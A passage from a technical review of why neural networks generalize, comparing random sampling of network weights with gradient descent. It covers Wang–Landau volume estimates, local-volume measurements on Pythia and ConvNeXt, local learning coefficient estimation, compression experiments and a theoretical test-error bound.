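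The experiments stopped at 32 images because larger sets would have taken too much computation. If a random network had an independent 50% chance of labeling each image correctly, it would fit 16 images about once in 65,536 draws and 32 images about once in 4.3 billion.

Whether this refutes the volume hypothesis depends on what we mean by explaining "most" of generalization. Guessing gives 50% accuracy here, so random sampling accounts for 33 of the 46 points by which SGD beats guessing. But random sampling has an error rate of 17%, compared with under 4% for SGD, so SGD avoids more than three quarters of the mistakes that a typical network that fits the training data perfectly would make.

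### The Wang–Landau method

To go beyond 32 images, researchers borrowed a method from statistical physics that Fugao Wang and David Landau published in 2001. It estimates how many states a system has at each energy, even when some energies are many orders of magnitude rarer than others. For a network, a state is a setting of the weights, and energy is replaced by the numbers of training images (A) and test images (Q) that the network classifies correctly. The researchers used the method to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with those two scores. Among settings that get every training image right, the test accuracy with the largest g is the one we should expect from guess-and-check.

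An ordinary random walk through the weights would spend practically all its time among networks that classify badly, because there are so many more of them. Suppose we already knew g. We could propose small random changes to the weights and accept each with probability

min(1, g(old scores) / g(new scores)).

The walk would then visit every pair of scores equally often. In an example with just two scores, one has 1,000 settings, the other has one, and each proposal picks any of the 1,001 settings at random. A proposal leads from the common score to the rare one with probability 1/1,001, and the walk always accepts it. A proposal leads back with probability 1,000/1,001, but the walk accepts it with probability 1/1,000, so the probability of moving back is also 1/1,001.

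We don't know g, so the method learns it during the walk:

1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every pair of scores, and set a factor f to e, about 2.72.
2. Change a few weights at random and accept or reject the change by the rule above, using the current estimate of g.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of scores by f and record the visit. Scores that the walk visits often become less attractive, which pushes it towards rarer ones.
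4. When every pair of scores has had nearly the same number of visits (say, at least 80% of the average), clear the record and replace f with its square root.
5. Repeat from step 2 until f is almost exactly 1.

The early rounds quickly give a rough estimate, and the later ones refine it. The result gives g only up to a constant factor, which is enough to locate the peak.

### Experiments that favour sampling

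*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied the method to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Physicists call the logarithm of a volume entropy. Among networks with no training errors, the test accuracies that occupied the most volume in parameter space were very high, and they rose with depth, unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

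*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this to other tasks. It combined the method with molecular simulation, treating the weights as the positions of particles and the loss as their energy, so the weights could vary continuously. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many of these tasks the test scores that occupied the most volume at low training loss were at least as good as those of carefully tuned SGD. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that high-volume states generally outperform those that SGD finds, and that the advantage is larger in narrow networks.

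This result is stronger than the volume hypothesis needs, since random sampling only has to do about as well as SGD. It may partly reflect the difficulty of training narrow networks, where SGD could have fallen behind because it got stuck. If so, the comparison is better evidence about optimization than about which solutions fill the most volume.

### From 30 images to 600

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the results conflicted because the experiments used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images, while Yang and colleagues used what Pakman and colleagues class as large samples. To explore the range between them, Pakman and colleagues ran the Wang–Landau method on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with 30, 300 and 600 training images, divided equally among the ten classes.

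The base network had one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers. Each of its 75,958 weights was either +1 or −1, so there were 2^75,958 possible networks. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had 128 hidden units instead of 64. In most runs, each proposed change flipped three to nine weights. To save time, the walk covered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-point range around the peak. Several walkers explored overlapping parts of this range in parallel and occasionally swapped networks. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

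For comparison, they trained the same networks with a method that lets gradient descent work with binary weights. One version used all the training images at each step (gradient descent) and the other used small batches (SGD). On MNIST with the base network, random sampling reached 28.5% accuracy with 30 training images and gradient descent reached 58.7%. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The table shows each trained version's lead over random sampling in percentage points.

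| Network | Gradient descent, 30 images | 300 | 600 | SGD, 30 images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
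| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

Every gap is smaller at 600 images than at 30, but most of the decrease happens before 300. Between 300 and 600 images, the gap to gradient descent grows from 8.3 to 12.6 points in the deeper MNIST network, and the gap to SGD grows in three of the six rows. Some of these changes are probably noise. For example, the accuracy of gradient descent in the deeper MNIST network varied between runs by about five points either way.

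Gradient descent also beat SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so its advantage over random sampling doesn't come from the noise of small batches. If anything, the noise brought the results closer to those of random sampling, as we would expect if it made SGD more like a posterior sampler or if it just made training worse.

The accuracy gap in percentage points has to shrink as both methods approach 100%, so it helps to compare errors as well. In the base MNIST network, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. By this measure, gradient descent's advantage grew over that range in all three MNIST networks and shrank in all three Fashion-MNIST networks.

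We can also compare the methods by how much they improve on the 10% accuracy of guessing. In the base MNIST network, random sampling achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement with 30 images and 83% with 600. By this measure, volume accounts for most of the generalization at 600 images, even though the typical perfect fit still makes twice as many mistakes as the one found by gradient descent.

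Random sampling also needs considerably more data. In all six rows, it did worse with 600 images than either trained version did with 300.

These results don't show whether the gap eventually closes. If the gap between random sampling and gradient descent in the base MNIST network kept falling at its average rate between 30 and 600 images, it would still be about four points at 60,000 images, the size of the full training set. But this extrapolates very far from only three measurements, and the gap could just as well close sooner or level off.

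The conflicting results may be due to the width of the networks as well as the amount of data. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the advantage of random sampling disappeared once the network was wide enough. The experiments also differed in the type of weights and the training method, so we can't isolate the cause.

The experiments also disagree about width and depth. Pakman and colleagues found that random sampling usually did about two points better in the wider network, while Peleg and Hein found no benefit from width. Depth had mixed effects in one study and mostly bad effects in the other. Pakman and colleagues attributed these differences to the particular networks and datasets used.

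### Volume or simplicity?

Even where random sampling does well, Pakman and colleagues regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, because which weights "generalize well" depends on the target. Suppose we kept the training set but swapped the labels of all the ones and sevens in the test set. Every function that fits the training set would occupy the same volume as before, but the functions that had generalized well would now get about a fifth of the test images wrong.

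The researchers think that most of the volume of parameters that fit the training data belongs to simple functions, and that networks with these parameters generalize because the correct labelling is also simple. In every network they tested, the curve of volume against test accuracy got narrower with more training images. They suggest that the volume is concentrating on fewer functions.

A narrow curve doesn't by itself indicate a useful bias. A lookup table that guesses the label of each new image would get about 10% of the 10,000 test images right, give or take 0.3 points, so its curve would be very narrow. The position of the peak is better evidence. It was at 75% for the base MNIST network with 600 images, but this shows only that the prior suits the task. The experiment measured accuracy, not complexity, so the evidence linking the prior to simplicity comes from the earlier work on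 Boolean functions and from Mingard and colleagues, who found that high-probability labellings of MNIST tended to have a low critical sample ratio.

Gradient descent may add its own bias toward simple functions to that of the function prior. Peleg and Hein found that it produces larger margins than guess-and-check, and a function with large margins is less sensitive to small changes in the image. The critical sample ratio measures nearly the same sensitivity. If gradient descent does add a bias, both sides of the dispute over SGD could be right that simplicity explains generalization, and they would disagree only about how much of the bias exists before training starts.

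### If the gap lasts

A gap that persisted with large datasets would count against the strong form of the volume hypothesis. The function prior determines exactly how well guess-and-check performs, so it can't explain why a trained network does better. Supporters of the hypothesis could still say that the prior accounts for most of the generalization, as it does in the base MNIST network at 600 images, and that training adds the rest, but they would have to give up the claim that any fair search would do as well.

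They also couldn't appeal to small initial weights, as one can for products of matrices. In ReLU networks like those of Peleg and Hein, rescaling the weights doesn't change which classifications random sampling finds. Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantees would still hold, but they limit the error of random sampling and don't rule out a method that does better.

The consequences for singular learning theory are less direct, because guess-and-check does not sample from the theory's posterior. Watanabe's formulas use a smooth loss, and the posterior weight of a parameter setting falls gradually as its loss rises. With cross-entropy, networks that score the correct class far above the others therefore get more weight than networks that barely get the labels right. This can make a large difference when there are few data, as in the example of two correlated images. A gap between SGD and guess-and-check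 might therefore disappear if researchers sampled from the smooth posterior instead. The closest test is the squared-error experiment of Mingard and colleagues, in which the sampler did slightly better than SGD.

If a gap remained even then, the λ/n formula would still be correct for Bayesian learners, but it would not give the error of a network trained by SGD. The theory could still have a more limited use, explaining which of two nearby solutions training moves to. The binary networks can't help settle this because they have a finite number of settings, which makes λ zero for every function, as it was for Boolean functions with the all-or-nothing loss.

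Gradient descent could also generalize worse than random sampling. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass before it can crystallize. It argues that gradient-based training can "cool" the weights too quickly and trap a network in a solution that doesn't generalize, even though solutions that do generalize have more volume. Volume would then explain where a network eventually ends up, but we would need a theory of the training process to predict when it gets there, or whether it does before training stops.

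Mapping the whole range of volumes is already very slow for a network with 76,000 binary weights. For larger networks, researchers have to measure something more limited, such as the volume around a single trained network. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) set out to measure this volume in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*.

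## Language models and image networks with measured volumes

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability that a network with weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution will be close to a given trained network and behave almost identically. They call this probability the trained network's local volume. Because they examine one solution at a time rather than every network that fits the training data, they could apply the method to a language model with 31 million weights.

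### Local volume

The neighbourhood of a trained network is the set of points we can reach by moving in a straight line from its weights before the network's behaviour changes by more than a fixed tolerance. The local volume is the share of the initialization distribution that lies inside this neighbourhood. It excludes equally good networks that we can't reach along such a line.

Scherlis and Belrose mostly measure the change in behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original network's predictions and the altered network's. Their usual tolerance is 0.01 nats, where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. For a yes-or-no question, this is roughly the difference between predicting 50% and predicting 57%.

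They use the initialization distribution because ordinary volume can be infinite. In one set of handwritten digits, for example, several pixels are never used, so the weights on those pixels can grow indefinitely without changing the predictions.

The LLC describes only how fast V(ε) shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero. Scherlis and Belrose want V(ε) itself, including the volume constant c, over a wide range of tolerances. This lets them compare networks that lie far apart in weight space. They can also study networks in the middle of training, which aren't at a minimum of the loss, because the KL divergence from the network being studied is always zero at that network. Their method needs only a modest number of samples, while the usual way of estimating the LLC needs long sampling runs.

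### Why random directions miss most of the volume

The estimate starts from a method by Huang and colleagues. Choose a random direction, find the distance r to the edge of the neighbourhood, and repeat this for perhaps 100 directions. If the network has d weights, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of r^d over all directions. (Using the initialization distribution changes the calculation along each line but not the basic idea.)

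This estimate is correct on average, but in practice it is nearly always far too small. Take a neighbourhood in 1,000 dimensions that extends 1 unit along half of the axes and 100 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, so the short ones limit it, and it reaches the edge at a distance of about 1.4. The estimate is then too small by a factor of about 7^1000, or 850 orders of magnitude. With a million dimensions, the error would be 850,000 orders of magnitude.

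A few directions lie almost entirely along the long axes. Sampling them would correct the average, but they are so rare that nobody will ever draw one, so taking a few thousand more samples makes hardly any difference.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by preconditioning. They stretch the random directions along the axes where they expect the behaviour to change slowly, then correct for having sampled those directions too often. In the example, stretching the second half of the axes by a factor of 100 would make every sample give exactly the right volume. For a real network, they estimate how sharply the behaviour curves along each weight from the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps.

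In a network with 4,810 weights, this raised the estimate a lot. Using the full matrix of second derivatives barely helped, though it should have worked at least as well. Scherlis and Belrose found this surprising and could only suggest that it might be a form of overfitting.

A higher estimate is almost certainly better, because the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 1 in 10^m. We can therefore treat each estimate as a lower bound. But we can't tell which of two volumes is larger from lower bounds alone, and Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

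### One language model in 360 million digits

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout training. For Pythia 31M, which has about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a local volume of

10^(−3.6 × 10⁸)

at a tolerance of 0.01 nats. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

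They also varied the tolerance and found that V(ε) was roughly proportional to ε^(d/2). By this relation, reducing the tolerance from 1 nat to 0.01 reduces the volume by a factor of 10^d, or 10^(31 million), which accounts for about 31 million of the 360 million digits. The other 329 million come from the constant of proportionality c, the volume that the same relation would give at 1 nat. The exponent would account for half of the digits only at a tolerance of about 10^(−21) nats, which corresponds to 10^21 examples by the 1/n rule.

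The constant is more than ten digits per weight. Some of this is the precision that each weight needs, some reflects how far training has moved the weights from their typical starting values, and an unknown part is estimation error. The whole estimate is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits a file could use to store each weight. Either the estimated volume is still much too low, or the initialization distribution is a poor guide to the values of trained weights, or both.

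We can learn very little about generalization from the 360 million digits alone. If two networks fit the training data equally well, their odds under random sampling are the ratio of their volumes, so any digits they have in common cancel. If both volumes have the slope d/2, the 31 million digits from the exponent cancel too, and only the constants matter. A remaining difference of one millionth of the total, or 360 digits, would still mean odds of 10^360 to 1. We can therefore compare two networks reliably only if the errors in their volume estimates are nearly the same, or much smaller than the difference between the estimates.

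### Networks trained to generalize badly

Scherlis and Belrose compared two ConvNeXt image classifiers, each with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by adding a term to its loss that rewarded bad predictions on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still had a low loss on the ordinary training images but did worse on new ones.

At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. The difference appeared on test images and on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably. We could therefore detect the poor generalization without the poisoned images.

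For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the other network's only after about 30,000 steps, when its losses on the validation and poison sets also began to diverge sharply. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra term slowed all learning at first, and a network that has learned less needs less precise weights. The volume of Pythia 31M also shrank throughout training, quickly at first and then more smoothly. A large volume can therefore mean a network has found a simple solution or hasn't learned much yet.

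The poisoned network also had an extra task, so we would expect it to need more precise weights even if volume played no role in ordinary training. The result is consistent with the volume hypothesis, but it doesn't show that ordinary training avoids bad solutions because their volumes are small.

To show that, we would also need to know how training distributes its results. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. In a simple bowl-shaped loss, for example, gradient descent narrows the spread of the weights much faster in steep directions than in shallow ones. If two regions both fit the training data, the odds that training ends in one instead of the other are the ratio of their volumes times the ratio of the average densities with which training fills them. Scherlis and Belrose propose the weaker hypothesis that the ratio of volumes matters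 more. The ConvNeXt experiment estimates only the volumes. To test the hypothesis much more directly, they suggest measuring the share of starting points that lead to a given behaviour.

### A slope with no sign of degeneracy

The measured slope was consistent with the regular value of d/2 for Pythia 31M, and for ConvNeXt at tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01. Supporters of singular learning theory expect a neural network's slope to be far below d/2.

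One of Scherlis and Belrose's two explanations is that the KL divergence is less singular than the training loss, because networks with the same loss can make different predictions. This is plausible, although their example of unused pixels shows that the KL divergence can also have perfectly flat directions.

Their other explanation, that the Gaussian initialization distribution cuts off the flat directions, is less convincing. A direction that never affects the predictions contributes the same factor to the volume at every tolerance, so cutting it off makes the volume finite but doesn't make the slope steeper.

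The estimation method could also produce this slope. Suppose that only 500 of a network's 1,000 weights affect its predictions, and that the change in behaviour is the sum of the squares of those 500. The true volume at tolerance ε is then proportional to ε^250. A random direction has about half of its squared length in the weights that matter, so it reaches the edge at a distance r of about √(2ε). The estimate is proportional to r^1000, and therefore to ε^500. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 lowers the true volume by 500 orders of magnitude and the estimate by 1,000.

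The estimated slope is therefore d/2 even though half of the weights are free. Preconditioning can correct this only if it stretches the directions so far along the free weights that they leave the bulk of the initialization distribution before reaching the tolerance. So the measured slope is weak evidence against degeneracy, and the 31 million digits attributed to the exponent are also uncertain.

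### Estimating the exponent by sampling

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate the exponent without measuring the volume. They start from the trained weights w* and sample nearby weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²),

where L is the training loss and n is the number of examples. The factor β, which they set to 1/log n, weakens the influence of the data. The term with γ acts like a spring that holds the samples near w*. The estimate is then

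λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

This works because, if we ignore the spring and suppose that V(ε) = cε^λ, the excess loss multiplied by nβ has a gamma distribution with mean λ. The constant c multiplies the weight of every sample by the same factor, so it cancels when the distribution is normalized. The estimate therefore leaves out c, which accounts for most of the digits in the local volume of Pythia 31M.

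For large networks, Lau and colleagues draw the samples with a modified SGD that adds the pull of the spring and some random noise to each step. They found the estimates accurate in networks of up to 100 million weights without activation functions, for which the exact values are known. They also trained ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy, even though most of the training losses fell almost to zero. The estimates evidently reflect something relevant to generalization, but the settings could affect accuracy and the LLC separately, so this doesn't show that a lower LLC causes better accuracy.

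The spring also affects what we measure. If the loss in some direction is ½hx² at a distance x from w*, a perfect sampler gives that direction a contribution of

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. Directions with a curvature h far above γ/(nβ) count as one half each, and those far below it count for almost nothing. In their work on Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so a direction needs a curvature of 10 to count for half of its full value.

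This may be one reason why their estimates, which they call unrealistic, are only in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. For Pythia 31M, the slope found from random directions would mean a λ of about 15 million. Neither method is likely to give the true exponent, because random directions can miss the flat directions and the spring keeps the sampler from detecting the shallow ones.

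Choosing β is also difficult. According to Urdshals and colleagues, 1/log n is the only setting with a theoretical justification, but it didn't give them stable estimates. Cullen and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate at several values of β and extrapolating to the limit, since the bias should shrink in proportion to 1/log(nβ). Larger values of β keep the samples closer to the solution but make the estimate noisier, while values that are too small can let the sampler move to a different solution.

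The formula also assumes that w* is a minimum. In the middle of training, the sampler can find lower losses nearby, so it is unclear which loss to subtract. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, uses the variance of the sampled losses instead. The variance of the gamma distribution is also λ, and it doesn't change when we add a constant to every loss. Small batches add noise to the variance, so Cai evaluates the loss repeatedly at the same weights to estimate this noise and subtract it.

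The correction can reverse the apparent trend. In five small networks trained on MNIST, the corrected variance fell until midway through training and then rose, while the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100. Cai notes that the corrected value still depends on the strength of the spring and equals λ only under further conditions.

### Compressing Pythia

Compression offers an independent check on these estimates. A network that tolerates large changes to its weights should lose little accuracy when every weight is rounded to one of a few allowed values. Urdshals and colleagues found the fewest values they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. They did this for Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training.

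Models with higher LLC estimates needed more levels. The relation was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of at least 0.98, but the fits leave out checkpoints from the rest of training. A cruder rounding method gave a less linear relation. Models with a higher LLC were also mostly harder to compress by replacing weight matrices with products of thinner ones, but in the largest model this relation flattened late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each weight also gave the expected pattern, but adding the same amount to every weight gave a more complicated one.

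Both quantities tend to rise during training, so they would be correlated even if they measured different things. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similarly shaped curves. Comparing networks at the same stage of training would be a harder test.

Their theory also explains less of the result than the straight lines suggest. They argue that each rounding cell should be no larger than the volume of near-solutions. If that volume is cε^λ, the number of bits needed per weight is

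(λ/d) log₂(1/ε) + (1/d) log₂(1/c).

The formula keeps only the first term (with a small correction for the multiplicity), because the second, a constant, doesn't grow as ε shrinks. But at the tolerance used, 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the first term is λ/d, which is at most half a bit. For an estimated λ of 300 in a model with 31 million weights, it is about 0.00001 bits. The rounding scheme uses at least two bits per weight, so nearly all the bits must come from the constant or from the inefficiency of rounding. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, but the plotted lines use the number of levels, which doubles with each extra bit.

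The experiments are therefore good evidence that LLC estimates track how precisely Pythia's weights need to be set, at least within a single training run. They don't show that this precision depends on the exponent.

### More data, smaller volumes

Large volumes do not always go with good generalization. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that networks trained on more data had smaller volumes, even though they generalize better. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and measured all their volumes using the loss on the same small sample.

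A simple MNIST network reached a test accuracy of 97.7% when trained on all 60,000 images and 67.5% when trained on 60. Both versions fit those 60 images, but the less accurate one had a much larger volume of weights with a loss below 0.1 on them. Training on the 60 images therefore missed a better solution that also fit them, as we would expect if training favours large volumes.

Adding data shrank the volumes of nearly all the solutions. Solutions from small datasets soon exceeded the loss threshold on images they hadn't been trained on, which left those from larger datasets with the largest volumes. For the image tasks, the longest distance one could move from a solution before reaching the threshold followed a power law in the number of training examples. In the simple MNIST network, ten times as much data reduced this distance by a factor of about 1.5. For a network with 100,000 weights,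 that would reduce the volume by about 18,000 orders of magnitude.

Fan and colleagues distinguish the claim that training finds solutions with large volumes from the claim that such solutions generalize best. Their image experiments support the first claim, but comparisons between networks trained on different amounts of data contradict the second. With a fixed dataset, however, smaller batches led to larger volumes and better accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks out flat regions. The batch-size result is consistent with the lower LLCs that Lau and colleagues found. Incorrect labels usually made volumes smaller, even when the mislabelled examples were only about 3% of the original dataset.

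A volume or an LLC can therefore help rank networks that fit the same data about equally well, but it doesn't measure quality in general. The Pythia models became more complex by both measures as they learned.

Fan and colleagues used 500 random directions without Scherlis and Belrose's preconditioning, so their volumes are probably far too small. But on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average, shortest and longest distances all gave the same ranking. The fixed loss threshold of 0.1 may also have favoured the networks trained on the small sample. If a network trained on more data starts with a slightly higher loss on that sample, its loss can rise less before reaching the threshold.

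The pattern didn't hold for two tasks, points on a spiral and modular arithmetic. In both, the solutions found with larger datasets sometimes had smaller volumes than others that fit the same data. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be so many of these solutions that together they still fill more space, but testing this would require counting them. The volumes also varied about as much between random starting points as between dataset sizes.

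In modular arithmetic, the volume kept shrinking during grokking while test accuracy rose, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC fell as their network began to generalize. Both can happen in the same network, because a solution can have a lower exponent and a much smaller constant. But the two experiments used different networks and tolerances, so we can't tell whether this explains their results. Fan and colleagues think the final solution is simple as an algorithm even though it occupies a small volume. If so, the volume around a single solution is an unreliable measure of simplicity.

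### A guarantee for test error

In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) say that the link between the LLC and generalization had been only empirical, and that the existing theory for λ covered only Bayesian learning. They prove a bound that applies to any training method, if training ends close enough to a set of weights with the lowest possible expected loss on new data.

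Let λ be the LLC at those best weights. For all weights within a small distance δ of them, with probability at least 1 − exp(−nη²/2B²),

loss on new data ≤ training loss + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here B is the largest loss in the neighbourhood, L and C are constants that depend on the model, and η is a margin that we can choose. The number of weights doesn't appear explicitly. The model must be able to match the best possible predictor, and the loss must be smooth in the same strict sense as in Watanabe's theorems. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks, and Muta and Imaizumi found that their experiments with ReLU didn't clearly support the theory.

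The proof first shows that the expected loss curves in at most 2λ directions at the best weights. It then shows that the losses of nearby networks vary mainly in those directions, apart from an error that depends on δ. A limited number of examples is therefore enough to keep the training loss close to the loss on new data for every network in the neighbourhood.

The second step gives a bound in terms of the number of curved directions, and Muta and Imaizumi then replace that number with 2λ. Since 2λ is never smaller than the number of curved directions, this can only weaken the bound. The theorem shows that a low λ is sufficient for a small bound, but counting the curved directions gives a bound at least as small without singular learning theory.

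The bound is also very loose. With λ = 100 and L = B = 1, the square-root term is about 5.5 for 60,000 examples, although the loss can't exceed 1. The square-root term falls below 1 only after about 1.8 million examples. The term Cδ² doesn't shrink with more data unless the trained network also lies within a smaller distance of the best weights.

The theorem's main limitation is its assumption that training ends near weights that already generalize as well as possible. Networks close enough to such weights will generalize well simply because the loss is continuous. The theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss near those weights, but it doesn't explain why training ends there rather than near weights that fit the training data but generalize poorly.

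Muta and Imaizumi's example with products of matrices shows how little we can learn about a particular function from λ. Three settings of the weights produce the same 10×3 matrix and therefore have the same test error, but the LLC is 7 at two of them and 10.5 at the third.
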